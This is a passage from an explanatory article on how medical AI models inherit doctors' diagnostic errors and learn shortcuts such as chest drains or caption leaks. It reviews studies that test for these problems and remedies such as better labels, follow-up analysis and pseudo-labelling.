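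All seven readers did slightly worse with the AI summaries than with copied text. When inserted text made up a quarter of the record, scores for how closely the wording matched the clinician's version were 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points lower. When it made up half, a language model judge rated the main reader's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with randomly copied passages. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest, about half the variation between repeated runs of a single summary.

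The content of the AI summaries seems to be the cause, since having a model reword the copied text made almost no difference. When the record included AI summaries, the readers wrote longer accounts with more claims that were missing from the clinician's version. The share of claims that contradicted the clinician's version barely changed, so some of the extra claims may have been true details that the clinician had left out.

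### Possible diagnoses that nobody suspected

The second experiment is more relevant to diagnostic error. Liu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who, only because the patient keeps asking, writes that a cancer is unlikely to have returned. An AI scribe might record the recurrence as a possibility that the doctor is seriously considering.

To imitate such mistakes, the researchers chose a diagnosis that seemed absent from the patient's record. They had a model reword a passage from the notes and add the diagnosis as an unconfirmed possibility. Each reader summarised the record with and without the addition. "Related" diagnoses often occur alongside the patient's main illness, and "unrelated" ones rarely do. The table shows how often the added diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the altered record.

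| Reader and insertions | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Main reader, insertions by another model | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Five other readers | 5.8% to 31.2% | 2.5% to 23.9% |

The seventh reader isn't included because the same model also judged the results. The gap between related and unrelated diagnoses was small enough to be due to chance. The other model's insertions were also much shorter, typically five or six words instead of 16, which may be why fewer of them got through.

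The readers almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, stating it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. This is partly because they were instructed to keep any uncertainty expressed in the notes. The two readers with the highest accuracy ratings on the original records also carried over the most insertions, perhaps because a model that summarises a record faithfully will include its mistakes.

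Standard quality scores did not reveal the problem. Across all readers, only 2 of 70 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, which is no more than chance would produce. One unsupported phrase barely changes the score of a whole summary, even if it matters a great deal to the patient.

A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of the main reader's summaries without knowing which summary in each pair came from the altered record. In 22 pairs, the clinician agreed with the automated judge about whether the diagnosis had carried over. But only 14 of the 24 insertions were errors, meaning possibilities that the record did not support. Most of the others were reasonable given the record. The researchers had searched for each diagnosis by its official title and a list of synonyms, so they could have missed a diagnosis recorded under another name.

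Seven of the 14 genuine errors carried over, and the clinician thought that five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The researchers chose equal numbers of pairs with and without a carried-over diagnosis, so the seven out of 14 can't be used to estimate how often such errors carry over.

The study doesn't show how often AI scribes make these mistakes, because the researchers inserted all of them on purpose. MIMIC-III is older than today's language models, so its original notes contain no text from them. The experiment also added AI text only once, whereas a real record could accumulate it over many visits.

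More importantly for training data, the study tested models that only read the altered notes as input and weren't trained on them. A possible diagnosis inserted into a note could become a wrong label if a developer's software treated "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia. This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

### Tumour outlines drawn by software

The evidence about training is more direct when a model supplies the labels. MAMA-MIA is a public collection of breast MRI scans from 1,506 patients with cancer. Each scan has one tumour outline from a panel of 16 expert radiologists and another from software trained on different data. The Dice score measures how closely two outlines match, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

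In *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) compared the software's outlines with the experts', which they treated as correct. The average Dice score was 0.808 for patients under 40, 0.820 for those aged 40 to 55, and 0.861 for older patients. The link with age remained after they accounted for which of the four source collections each scan came from, but age explained only about 1% of the variation in scores.

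In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), the same researchers then tested what happens when developers rely on the software's outlines. They trained new models on 349 patients from each age group and tested them on patients left out of training. The gap in the table is the difference between the best and worst age groups.

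| Outlines used for training | Outlines used for testing | Youngest | Middle | Oldest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | Experts' | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Experts' | Software's | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Software's | Experts' | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

Testing against the software's outlines made the age gap look 40% larger than it was. Parikh and colleagues warn that faulty labels could also hide such a gap, though they didn't here. Training on the software's outlines made the real gap 66% larger. The model's performance fell in all three age groups, and it fell most in the youngest.

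The gap was already 0.040 with the experts' outlines, so much of it did not come from the software's labels. Younger patients had larger and more varied tumours, but giving each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases reduced the gap only to 0.036.

The 66% figure is also less certain than it looks. Parikh and colleagues tested whether each gap could be due to chance, but report no test of whether the gaps differed from each other. In another experiment, they replaced only the labels for which the software had already done well. The gap in one version was 0.057, which they considered no meaningful change from 0.040.

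They also don't report what happens when the software's outlines are used for both training and testing, as a developer without expert labels would have to do.

### When the labels come from a similar model

*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) uses neck MRI scans from a collection called CSpineSeg. Experts outlined the bones and discs in about 40% of the scans. A model trained on those outlines then outlined the rest, and nobody reviewed its work.

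The researchers trained one model on both kinds of outline and another on expert outlines alone. On 76 new scans, the first model's average Dice score was 0.897 against the experts' outlines but 0.973 against the second model's. The two models had learned from many of the same examples and made similar mistakes, which counted as correct when the second model's outlines were the reference.

The gap between the best and worst age groups shrank from 0.027 to 0.006, so a developer who looked only at its size would have missed most of it. Yet only the smaller gap was statistically significant. Scores against the other model varied only about a quarter as much within each age group, which made a small difference between groups easier to distinguish from chance.

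The two studies found opposite effects because their labels had different origins. MAMA-MIA's software was trained on separate data and had its own weakness with younger patients, which added to the new model's apparent errors. In the neck study, the model and the labels shared many of their errors, so these largely cancelled out.

### Many rounds of retraining

If developers kept training each model on the last one's output, the errors could in principle persist indefinitely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses this kind of repeated training mathematically for language models and concludes that a relatively small amount of real data can keep it stable, even alongside a lot of AI-written text.

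A simple case shows why. Let P* be the correct probabilities, Pₜ the model's probabilities after round t, and α the share of real data in each new training set. With unlimited data, the next model learns the mixture

Pₜ₊₁ = αP* + (1 − α)Pₜ.

Each round therefore multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If 10% of the data is real, about 35% of the original error remains after ten rounds. If none of it is real, the error never shrinks.

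This is reassuring only if the real data is correct and independent of the model. If the data consists of ordinary diagnoses, repeated training will bring the model closer to doctors' habits, including their systematic errors. A diagnosis is also no longer independent of the model if the doctor read the model's risk score or summary before making it.

### What is known from working hospitals

These studies observed only parts of the loops in practice. Testing rates differed between groups of real patients, hospitals use AI scribes, and researchers have published datasets that contain machine-made labels. The evidence that retraining on altered records causes harm comes from simulations, and the evidence that unsupported diagnoses spread comes from an experiment with artificial notes. The MAMA-MIA and neck studies used real scans, but the researchers trained the models for the experiments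 and did not study their use in patient care.

Hospitals have had trouble with changing data. ACP Internist mentions one that temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19. But the shutdown followed a sudden change in patients and care, so it isn't evidence that the model had distorted its own data.

A feedback loop would be harder to notice. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that influence their own outcomes, says these effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording when and how predictions influence doctors' decisions, because most proposed remedies depend on that information.

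Adam and colleagues knew which deaths were false alarms because they had changed the labels themselves. But if a real patient dies after doctors follow a model's advice to stop treatment, nobody can observe whether the treatment would have worked, even with a complete log.

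## How to test whether a model has learned the disease

Ordinary tests count the doctors' diagnoses as correct, so they can't show whether a model is right about patients whose doctors were wrong. Researchers have several other tests, and passing some of them is stronger evidence than passing others. The easiest tests change the model's inputs. Testing the model at another hospital takes more work, and comparing its predictions with something other than the recorded diagnosis takes even more.

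### Hiding part of the input

The simplest test is to remove the evidence of disease and check what a model can still predict. Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on skin photographs with the lesion blacked out. This shows what other clues the images contain, but not whether a network trained on intact photographs uses them. If a network trained on the blacked-out images does no better than chance, the rest of the image probably contains little that this kind of network can use. A developer can instead black out the lesion only when testing a finished model, but the output is hard to interpret because the model wasn't trained on such images.

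The same test works for text. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (Nataraj, Das and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models that outline a lesion using an image and a short caption. A typical caption for a colonoscopy image is "one small pink circle polyp, located in right of the image". A program chose the size word by measuring the reference outline that researchers score the model against. It used "small" if the outline covered less than 8% of the image, "medium" for 8% to 30%, and "large" for anything above that. The model therefore received part of the answer, which a doctor in a clinic wouldn't have.

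To measure the leak, the researchers used a simple regression to predict each lesion's area from its caption alone. On six of seven test sets, the captions explained 54% to 77% of the variation in area (on a logarithmic scale), while shuffled captions explained none. A high score shows that the captions leak the answer, but not that a model uses the leak. A low score doesn't prove the captions are safe, either. On the seventh test set, the captions explained only 24% of the variation because 58 of the 60 included the word "small", yet the size word still provided most of the caption's benefit.

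Nataraj and colleagues edited the captions given to two published models to find out which words the models used. They tested the size word in colonoscopy captions and the phrase naming the affected parts of the lungs in chest X-ray captions. These words alone provided 84% to 98% of the improvement that the full caption gave over an empty one. Removing only these words lost 52% to 77% of the improvement, probably because the rest of the caption partly repeats the same information. Replacing "polyp" with "rock" did not worsen the results. The breast ultrasound captions revealed even more of the diagnosis. Of the 65 that described a lesion, 30 stated whether it was benign or malignant, always correctly.

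The leak also made the models worse at using the image. The researchers retrained one of them on captions without the size or lung-zone words and compared it with a version trained on full captions. When neither received a useful caption, the version trained without those words had a Dice score that was higher by 0.02 on colonoscopy images, 0.08 on breast ultrasound and 0.11 on chest X-rays. Traces of care could have a similar effect. For example, a network that can rely on a chest drain to detect a collapsed lung could learn less about what the lung itself looks like.

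### Comparing cases with and without the trace

Developers can also compare a model's performance on patients with and without a trace of care, as researchers did with chest drains, or before and after doctors act on a suspicion, as they did with sepsis. This requires no new images or training. But patients with a drain may differ from other patients in ways that make their disease easier or harder to see, so a performance gap doesn't prove that the model uses the drain. The model may also use the drain even when the gap is small, as the chest drain results showed.

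Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, developed a more direct comparison called OSCAR. It uses heat maps to rank the regions of an image by their influence on three models:

- the model under test
- a model trained to predict the suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex
- a model trained to predict the disease from data in which the shortcut is no help

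OSCAR correlates the other two models' rankings after removing whatever the third model's ranking can explain. A result near 1 means that the tested model and the shortcut model rely on the same regions for reasons that the disease doesn't explain, and a result near 0 means that they don't.

To check that this works, the researchers built models with an extreme shortcut. They chose 10,000 chest X-rays in which all but 25 of the women had fluid around the lungs and all but 25 of the men did not. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the image. It was 0.89 for a similar shortcut in brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. As they raised the share of exceptions in the chest X-rays to 40%, the correlation fell towards zero.

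A common alternative is to check whether a model's internal features reveal the patient's sex. In one study, a simple classifier predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.92 from the features of a model that used sex as a shortcut, and 0.91 from those of a model trained on balanced data, which relied on sex much less. A model can therefore contain information that has little effect on its diagnoses.

OSCAR can only test for a shortcut that somebody has already thought of and recorded for every image, so a low correlation for sex does not show whether the model relies on drains or scanners. The images must also be aligned so that the same region shows roughly the same part of the body in each. Achara and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. It also depends on heat maps, which made one bone X-ray model seem to rely on printed markers far more than it did.

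### Changing one thing in the picture

The experiment with surgical ink was more convincing because it used the same moles with and without the ink. Image generators can now change things that nobody could change in a real patient, including the disease. If a model has learned to recognise pneumonia, adding pneumonia to a normal X-ray should raise its estimate for pneumonia and leave unrelated estimates unchanged.

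Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used this approach to test for a shortcut based on other diseases rather than on an object. Very ill patients often have several diseases at once, so a model might learn that any abnormality makes all the others more likely. The researchers' program, RoentMod, adds one finding to an existing X-ray from a written instruction and is designed to keep the rest of the anatomy the same. Two radiology readers judged 745 of 800 edited images (93%) realistic. Each of the six findings that the researchers went on to use was present in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show it.

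The researchers then added single findings to normal X-rays and tested four existing models on the edited images. In all four, adding one finding changed the estimates for the others. The researchers measured these changes in percentiles, which show where a score ranks among the model's scores for the whole collection. In one model, ElixrB, adding other findings raised the scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points. Another, Ark+, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

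Some of these increases may have been correct, because RoentMod often adds more than the instruction asks for. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of images meant to show fluid in the lungs, which makes medical sense, but it also appeared in 35% to 50% of images edited to show each of the other findings. Such additions are a weaker explanation for why adding fluid in the lungs changed the estimates for a hernia. The readers also saw no real X-rays for comparison, so 93% may be too optimistic, and the edits could contain changes that only a network can detect. RoentMod's image generator was trained on hospital X-rays and their reports, so it may have learned some of the same associations as the models it tests.

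When Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on data that included edited X-rays, most of the unwanted changes disappeared. In internal tests, its AUROC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a model trained only on real images. However, it tended to underestimate one finding when another was present, probably because each edit was meant to add only one finding.

An editing test can also start from the model's output. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, examined five skin-cancer classifiers, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, the team trained image generators to make two altered versions of a photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these pairs and recorded the differences, without knowing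 which classifier had been used for each pair.

The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which changed in most pairs for every classifier. Reassuringly, the classifiers usually associated darker lesions with malignancy, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm, which associated darker lesions with benign diagnoses in images taken through a skin microscope, a type of image absent from its training data. The pairs also differed in the surrounding skin, including its hair, brown spots, texture and pinkness. Some of this could be useful, since hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is and brown spots can indicate sun exposure, but it's much harder to defend a diagnosis that depends on the colour of the lighting.

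The researchers checked the effect of colour separately by making 20,260 real photographs more or less pink. Consistent with the generated pairs, the classifier DeepDerm gave pinker images lower malignancy scores, while another classifier, Scanoma, gave them higher ones. The largest average change was 0.17 on DeepDerm's scale of 0 to 1, enough to move many lesions across a cut-off. The researchers couldn't easily check most of the other features this way. For example, nobody has a reliable way to change only the pattern of pigment in a photograph.

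Unlike OSCAR, this method can find shortcuts that nobody suspected, as long as a dermatologist can see and name the difference. But how often a feature appears in the pairs depends partly on how common it is and how easily the generator can change it, so this frequency doesn't measure how much the feature affects the diagnosis.

If an edit to an image changes the model's diagnosis but not the disease shown, that is strong evidence of a shortcut. If the diagnosis stays the same, the result applies only to the edits tested. These tests also cannot detect label errors. A model could use only the brain in a brain scan and still miss small strokes, because the scans used to produce its labels did not show them either.

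### Trying the model at another hospital

Testing a model on patients from another hospital, called external validation, can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that models trained on such data looked accurate on new images from the same sources but did much worse at other hospitals. Achara and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that side markers on X-rays can be shortcuts.

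DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also warned that a model can pass an external test while using a shortcut. Doctors everywhere put chest drains into patients with collapsed lungs, so a model that detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung can work well even at a hospital that wasn't in its training data.

The captions studied by Nataraj and colleagues are a clear example. Developers trained one model on colonoscopy images from the Kvasir-SEG collection. The table below shows the model's Dice scores. The other four collections in the table came from other centres, but the same template produced their captions.

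| Test images | Empty caption | Another image's caption | Correct caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-SEG | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| CVC-ClinicDB | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| CVC-300 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| CVC-ColonDB | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| BKAI-IGH | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The information leaked in the captions helped the model more at every new centre than at the original one. Without a caption, the model marked 12.3% of the average image from the new centres as polyp, when the true figure was 6.8%. Most polyps there were small, so even a caption from a different image often helped, because it made the model mark less. A developer who tested only with the correct captions would conclude that the model worked fairly well at new centres, even though much of its performance came from the answers in the captions.

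Hospitals can share label errors too. Suppose two hospitals each see 1,000 young patients with dizziness. At each hospital, 40 of these patients have had a stroke, but doctors recognise only 20. A model trained at one hospital will estimate the risk at 2%. The other hospital's records also show 20 strokes, so the model will look perfectly calibrated there, although the true risk at both hospitals is 4%.

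An external test is most useful when the new hospital's habits differ from those of the hospital where the training data came from. If a model depends on rulers in photographs of moles, testing it at a clinic that photographs every mole with a ruler would reveal the problem, but testing it at a clinic that measures only suspicious moles would not.

A poor result doesn't prove that a model uses shortcuts. Of the three image collections, only DDI was known to be new to all five skin-cancer classifiers, and all five performed poorly on it. DeGrave and colleagues point out that DDI includes more varied skin tones and rarer diseases, so the classifiers may have used the right part of the image but been trained on too few patients like these.

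### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

The strongest tests compare a model's predictions with something that doesn't depend on the original doctor's diagnosis. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) did this for heart attacks caused by a new blockage in the heart's arteries, using data from 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015.

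Confirming a blockage usually requires cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries. Doctors sometimes start with a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder. Patients had one of these tests after only 2.9% of visits. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then had a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery, which happened after 14.6% of tests. This label still depends on a cardiologist's decision to treat, but the cardiologist had much better information about the heart than the emergency doctor did.

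Their model estimated the chance of a positive test from 16,405 pieces of information, such as age, main symptom, and diagnoses and laboratory results from the previous two years. It received no data recorded after a nurse first assessed the patient, so it couldn't use the doctor's test orders from that visit.

The researchers first looked at patients who had been tested. Among new patients, about 1% of tests were positive in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55% in the tenth with the highest. Doctors had been worried enough to test all of these people, so the model's predictions contained information beyond the fact that a doctor had ordered a test.

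Comparing simple and complex versions of the model provides further evidence. A version with 49 variables best predicted whom doctors would test, while one with 224 best predicted the test results. The extra risk information in the larger version helped to predict positive tests but not doctors' decisions to test. A model that had only learned to imitate doctors wouldn't show this pattern.

The model's predictions are harder to judge for patients whom doctors didn't test. Even in the group with the highest predicted risk, doctors tested only 38.3%. The model might have found patients whose heart attacks doctors missed, or the doctors might have had good reasons not to test them. The doctors could see how a patient looked, hear the patient's full account and read the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

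This objection was partly right, as the doctors did have information that the original model lacked. Taken literally, the model's estimates implied 2,738 positive tests among the high-risk patients whom doctors hadn't tested, about ten times as many as doctors had found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added ECG recordings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

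The researchers therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and later diagnoses of heart attack or heart damage among untested patients over the next 30 days. Guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such events is above 2%.

| Untested patients | Had an event within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Everyone eligible for testing | 1.1% |
| Highest predicted risk | 7.5% |
| Highest predicted risk, no ECG | 4.3% |
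| Highest predicted risk, no troponin test | 6.6% |

The last two rows address another objection, that doctors had recognised the danger but thought the patients were too frail for treatment. An ECG is cheap and harmless, and doctors order one for almost anybody with a suspected heart problem, even if they can't offer surgery. So doctors probably weren't worried about the hearts of patients who didn't get one. These patients had a lower event rate than the high-risk group as a whole, which suggests that doctors' judgement had some predictive value, but their rate was still twice the guideline threshold.

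This is close to the evidence a developer would want. The model identified patients whom doctors apparently didn't suspect and who later came to harm. It ranked them usefully by risk but overestimated how high that risk was. However, the researchers had also given it predictions from another model, trained on the outcomes of other untested patients. A model trained only on test results might not have done as well.

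The outcomes weren't entirely independent of doctors, either. Death records came from a national register, but other events counted only if the patient returned to the same hospital system and somebody diagnosed the event. This probably made the event rates too low. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that a test would have prevented it.

### Busy shifts as an experiment

The best way to find out whether testing would have helped is to test some of these patients at random. Mullainathan and Obermeyer tried to approximate this using the hospital's existing records. The nurses who first assess patients can influence whether a doctor orders a test, for example by mentioning that a patient is sweating. Doctors therefore test a larger share of patients on some shifts than on others, and patients don't choose their shift on that basis. The researchers compared patients who arrived on different shifts,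 accounting for the hour, the day, the time of year and the patients' predicted risk.

On average, arriving on a shift that tested more made no significant difference to patients' health. But among patients with the highest predicted risk, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points (about a third) lower for those who arrived on the shifts that tested most than for those who arrived on the shifts that tested least. This result supports the model's ranking, because extra testing appeared to help the patients ranked as highest risk and not patients in general.

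Such a large benefit is hard to believe, though. On a Monday evening, for example, the highest-risk patients had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the shifts that tested most and a 16.8% chance on those that tested least. If testing explained the whole difference in deaths, about four in five of the extra tests would have had to save a life. Another of the study's estimates implies a testing gap of at least 14 percentage points, but even then, roughly one in six extra tests would have had to save a life.

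The estimate may be imprecise, or shifts that test more may also care for patients better in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that better care would have helped everybody, not only those at high risk of a heart attack. But the sickest patients could easily benefit most from an attentive nurse, so this doesn't settle the question.

They also repeated the parts of the study that didn't need information about shifts, using insurance claims for 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients, most of whom are 65 or older. Among the highest-risk patients whom doctors hadn't tested, 3.8% had a diagnosed event within 30 days and another 1.5% died. These records had no ECGs or laboratory results, so the researchers couldn't check whether doctors had suspected a heart problem. But the result makes it less likely that the original findings were specific to one hospital.

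### Whether the doctor would notice

Developers sometimes argue that a hidden shortcut matters less if a doctor checks the output. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Some received predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and some from models deliberately biased, for example towards predicting pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

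Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with heat maps as explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance, even though the heat maps could have revealed that these models were using the wrong evidence.

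A 2026 study led by MIT researchers was more encouraging about clinicians. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes how the study tested two groups on images of skin disease. People without medical training judged whether a mole was cancerous, while primary care clinicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses. The AI gave its prediction either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a written explanation from a language model.

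The untrained group became more accurate with AI, but mostly because they followed a model that was usually right. They trusted the written explanations whether or not these were correct, found vague ones more convincing, and were more confident in their wrong answers after reading an explanation. People deferred more to the model if they received the explanation before attempting a diagnosis. Clinicians were much better at rejecting wrong advice, and they did best when they saw only the model's prediction.

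The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Jabbour and colleagues' models made the same mistake whenever a patient had a certain feature, and the mistake was often plausible, since pneumonia is common in people over 80. The skin study used a different task, and its clinicians could compare the AI's answer with what they saw in the image. In both studies, the explanations did little to help clinicians catch mistakes.

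The skin study's lead author, Orson Xu, told Zewe that clinicians catch bad explanations because they compare the AI's answer with what they know and a diagnosis they have already formed. This works when the model makes a mistake the clinician wouldn't. If a model has learned from thousands of emergency doctors to blame a young woman's dizziness on her inner ear, an emergency doctor who checks its answer will probably agree.

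## Ways to reduce the problem

A doctor who shares a model's mistakes is unlikely to catch them, so developers need to deal with them earlier. They can choose better labels, estimate the results of tests that patients never had, change the inputs, or change how the model trains. Each remedy works on one of the two routes into the data and usually doesn't affect the other. For example, developers might use better labels to correct a missed stroke, but they would still have to stop the model from using a chest drain, perhaps by hiding it.

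### Asking patients about their pain

Osteoarthritis damages the joints, and doctors usually judge its severity in the knee by grading an X-ray. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grade misses something inside it. The grading scale dates from the 1950s, and its developers based it on a population that was not very diverse, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

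In *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict from each knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee, instead of the radiologist's grade. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review, reports that the training group had 2,877 people and the validation group had 1,295.

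Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If Black patients' pain were 10 points worse on average, adjusting for the grade would leave 9.1 points unexplained, and adjusting for the prediction would leave 5.7. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two percentages is wide, from 3.2 to 11.8. The improvement depended on a diverse training set, in which almost 20% of patients were Black.

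The network made its predictions from the X-ray, so it could learn to predict only pain that is related to something in the image. Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that "the pain is in the knee". Alternatively, the network may have recognised patients' race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients without finding any damage. Checking whether its predictions also track pain among patients of the same race helps to separate the two explanations.

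Patients' reports of pain also contain errors, because mood, sleep and painkillers affect them, and they don't show who would benefit from a knee replacement. For most diseases, patients can't supply the label, just as a dizzy patient can't tell whether she has had a stroke.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use software to choose which patients get extra help with complex health needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program whose risk scores were predictions of the cost of each patient's care. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

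The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, so the figure does not measure the effect of using a new label.

To test new labels, the researchers trained their own models on the same patients. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the software's manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost. With this label, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score was 84% smaller.

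This program didn't diagnose anything, but developers of diagnostic models make the same kind of choice when they decide what should count as a heart attack. Changing the label takes little work if the better measure is already on file. But the new label still depends on clinicians, because a chronic condition counts only if somebody has diagnosed it. People who rarely see doctors will therefore look healthier than they are.

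### Paying for better labels

If the records contain no better measure of the correct diagnosis, developers can ask several experts to read each case and use the majority answer. If each expert misreads 20% of cases, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong in 10.4% of cases with three readers and about 5.8% with five. A larger panel doesn't help if the readers all make the same mistakes, perhaps because a stroke is too small to appear on the scan.

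Panels are also expensive. Reading 10,000 images three times, at one minute per reading, takes 500 hours of specialists' time. Developers can save money by using the panel only for the validation and test sets. This can still help. In the largest group of mammograms that Stanley and colleagues mislabeled, correct validation labels alone prevented most of the damage. Developers can also have the panel review only the cases where a model disagrees with the existing label. But if the model has learned to repeat a common mistake, it will agree with the wrong labels, and nobody will review those cases.

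Following patients over time adds new information rather than another opinion about the existing data. A second MRI some days later can reveal a stroke that the first one missed, and a slow-growing cancer may become apparent after years. However, some patients move away or die of something else, and treatment can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed the disease. Follow-up can also produce false positive labels when a new illness develops, such as a stroke three weeks after a visit at which the patient had none.

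Hospitals can do a version of this with their existing records. Liberman and Newman-Toker described the approach in 2018 and named it SPADE, for Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error. The analyst picks a symptom and a dangerous disease that doctors could mistake for something milder, such as dizziness and stroke. The analyst can then start from stroke admissions and check earlier visits, as Newman-Toker and colleagues did in nine states, or start from patients whom doctors sent home and check for later admissions.

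In a hypothetical forward analysis, doctors send home 10,000 people diagnosed with an inner ear disorder, and 40 of them are admitted with a stroke within 30 days. If a similar group would normally have five strokes in that time, about 35 admissions are unexpected, and most of those probably involve a stroke or warning signs that the doctors missed.

SPADE was designed to measure how often hospitals make such errors, which is easier than correcting individual labels. It estimates that 35 of the 40 patients had missed strokes but doesn't identify which ones. A developer who changes all 40 labels to "stroke" will introduce about five new errors. If doctors missed 100 strokes, 65 will still have the wrong label, probably the milder ones that never led to an admission. A model trained on the corrected labels could therefore recognise severe missed strokes better than mild ones. The analyst also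 needs linked records from several hospitals, because patients may go to a different hospital the second time.

### Estimating the results of missing tests

When nobody can collect more information about untested patients, statistics can sometimes fill the gap. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, adapted a standard procedure called expectation-maximisation to groups that doctors test at different rates. The basic procedure has four steps:

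1. Keep the results of tested patients as their labels.
2. Use the current model to estimate the probability of disease for each untested patient.
3. Give each untested patient that probability as a provisional label, so that someone with a 5% risk counts as 5% of a case.
4. Retrain the model on the real and provisional labels, then return to step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

In the earlier example of undertesting, doctors tested 300 of 1,000 patients with atypical symptoms and found 30 cases. Counting everyone else as healthy gives a risk of 3%. At that risk, the 700 untested patients would include 21 cases, which makes 51 in total and raises the estimate to 5.1%. Repeating the calculation with the new estimate gives 6.6%, and further repetitions raise it until it settles at 10%, the true rate.

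Leaving out the untested patients would have given the same answer here. A fuller method can also estimate each patient's chance of being tested and check that the two estimates together match the share of positive labels. On simulated data and in a sepsis task, Chang and Wiens's method narrowed the performance gap between groups compared with the alternatives they tried, without lowering overall AUROC.

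The estimates are only as good as the assumptions behind them:

- **The inputs must include every reason for testing that is also related to the disease.** If doctors used something that isn't in the record to choose their 300 patients, and found 60 cases instead of 30, the basic procedure would settle at 20%, twice the true rate.
- **Doctors must have tested some patients of every kind.** If they never test young people with dizziness, the model has to guess their risk from that of older people.
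- **The test must be accurate, or its error rates must be known.** Otherwise the procedure spreads the test's mistakes to untested patients.

The first assumption probably fails in emergency departments, because doctors see and hear things that nobody writes down. This is partly why Mullainathan and Obermeyer's heart attack model overestimated the risk of untested patients. A hospital could avoid relying on the assumption by testing a small random sample of the patients whom doctors would otherwise leave untested, but it would have to pay for those tests and justify their risks.

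### Cropping, balancing and cutting off the record

The simplest way to stop a model from using a trace of clinical care, such as ink around a mole, is to remove it from the inputs. Cropping worked well for ink, but it can't remove a hair or a ruler that lies across the lesion. Software can cut out the lesion automatically, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei warn that such marks often interfere with this, and that the cutting can alter the image in ways that cause a wrong diagnosis.

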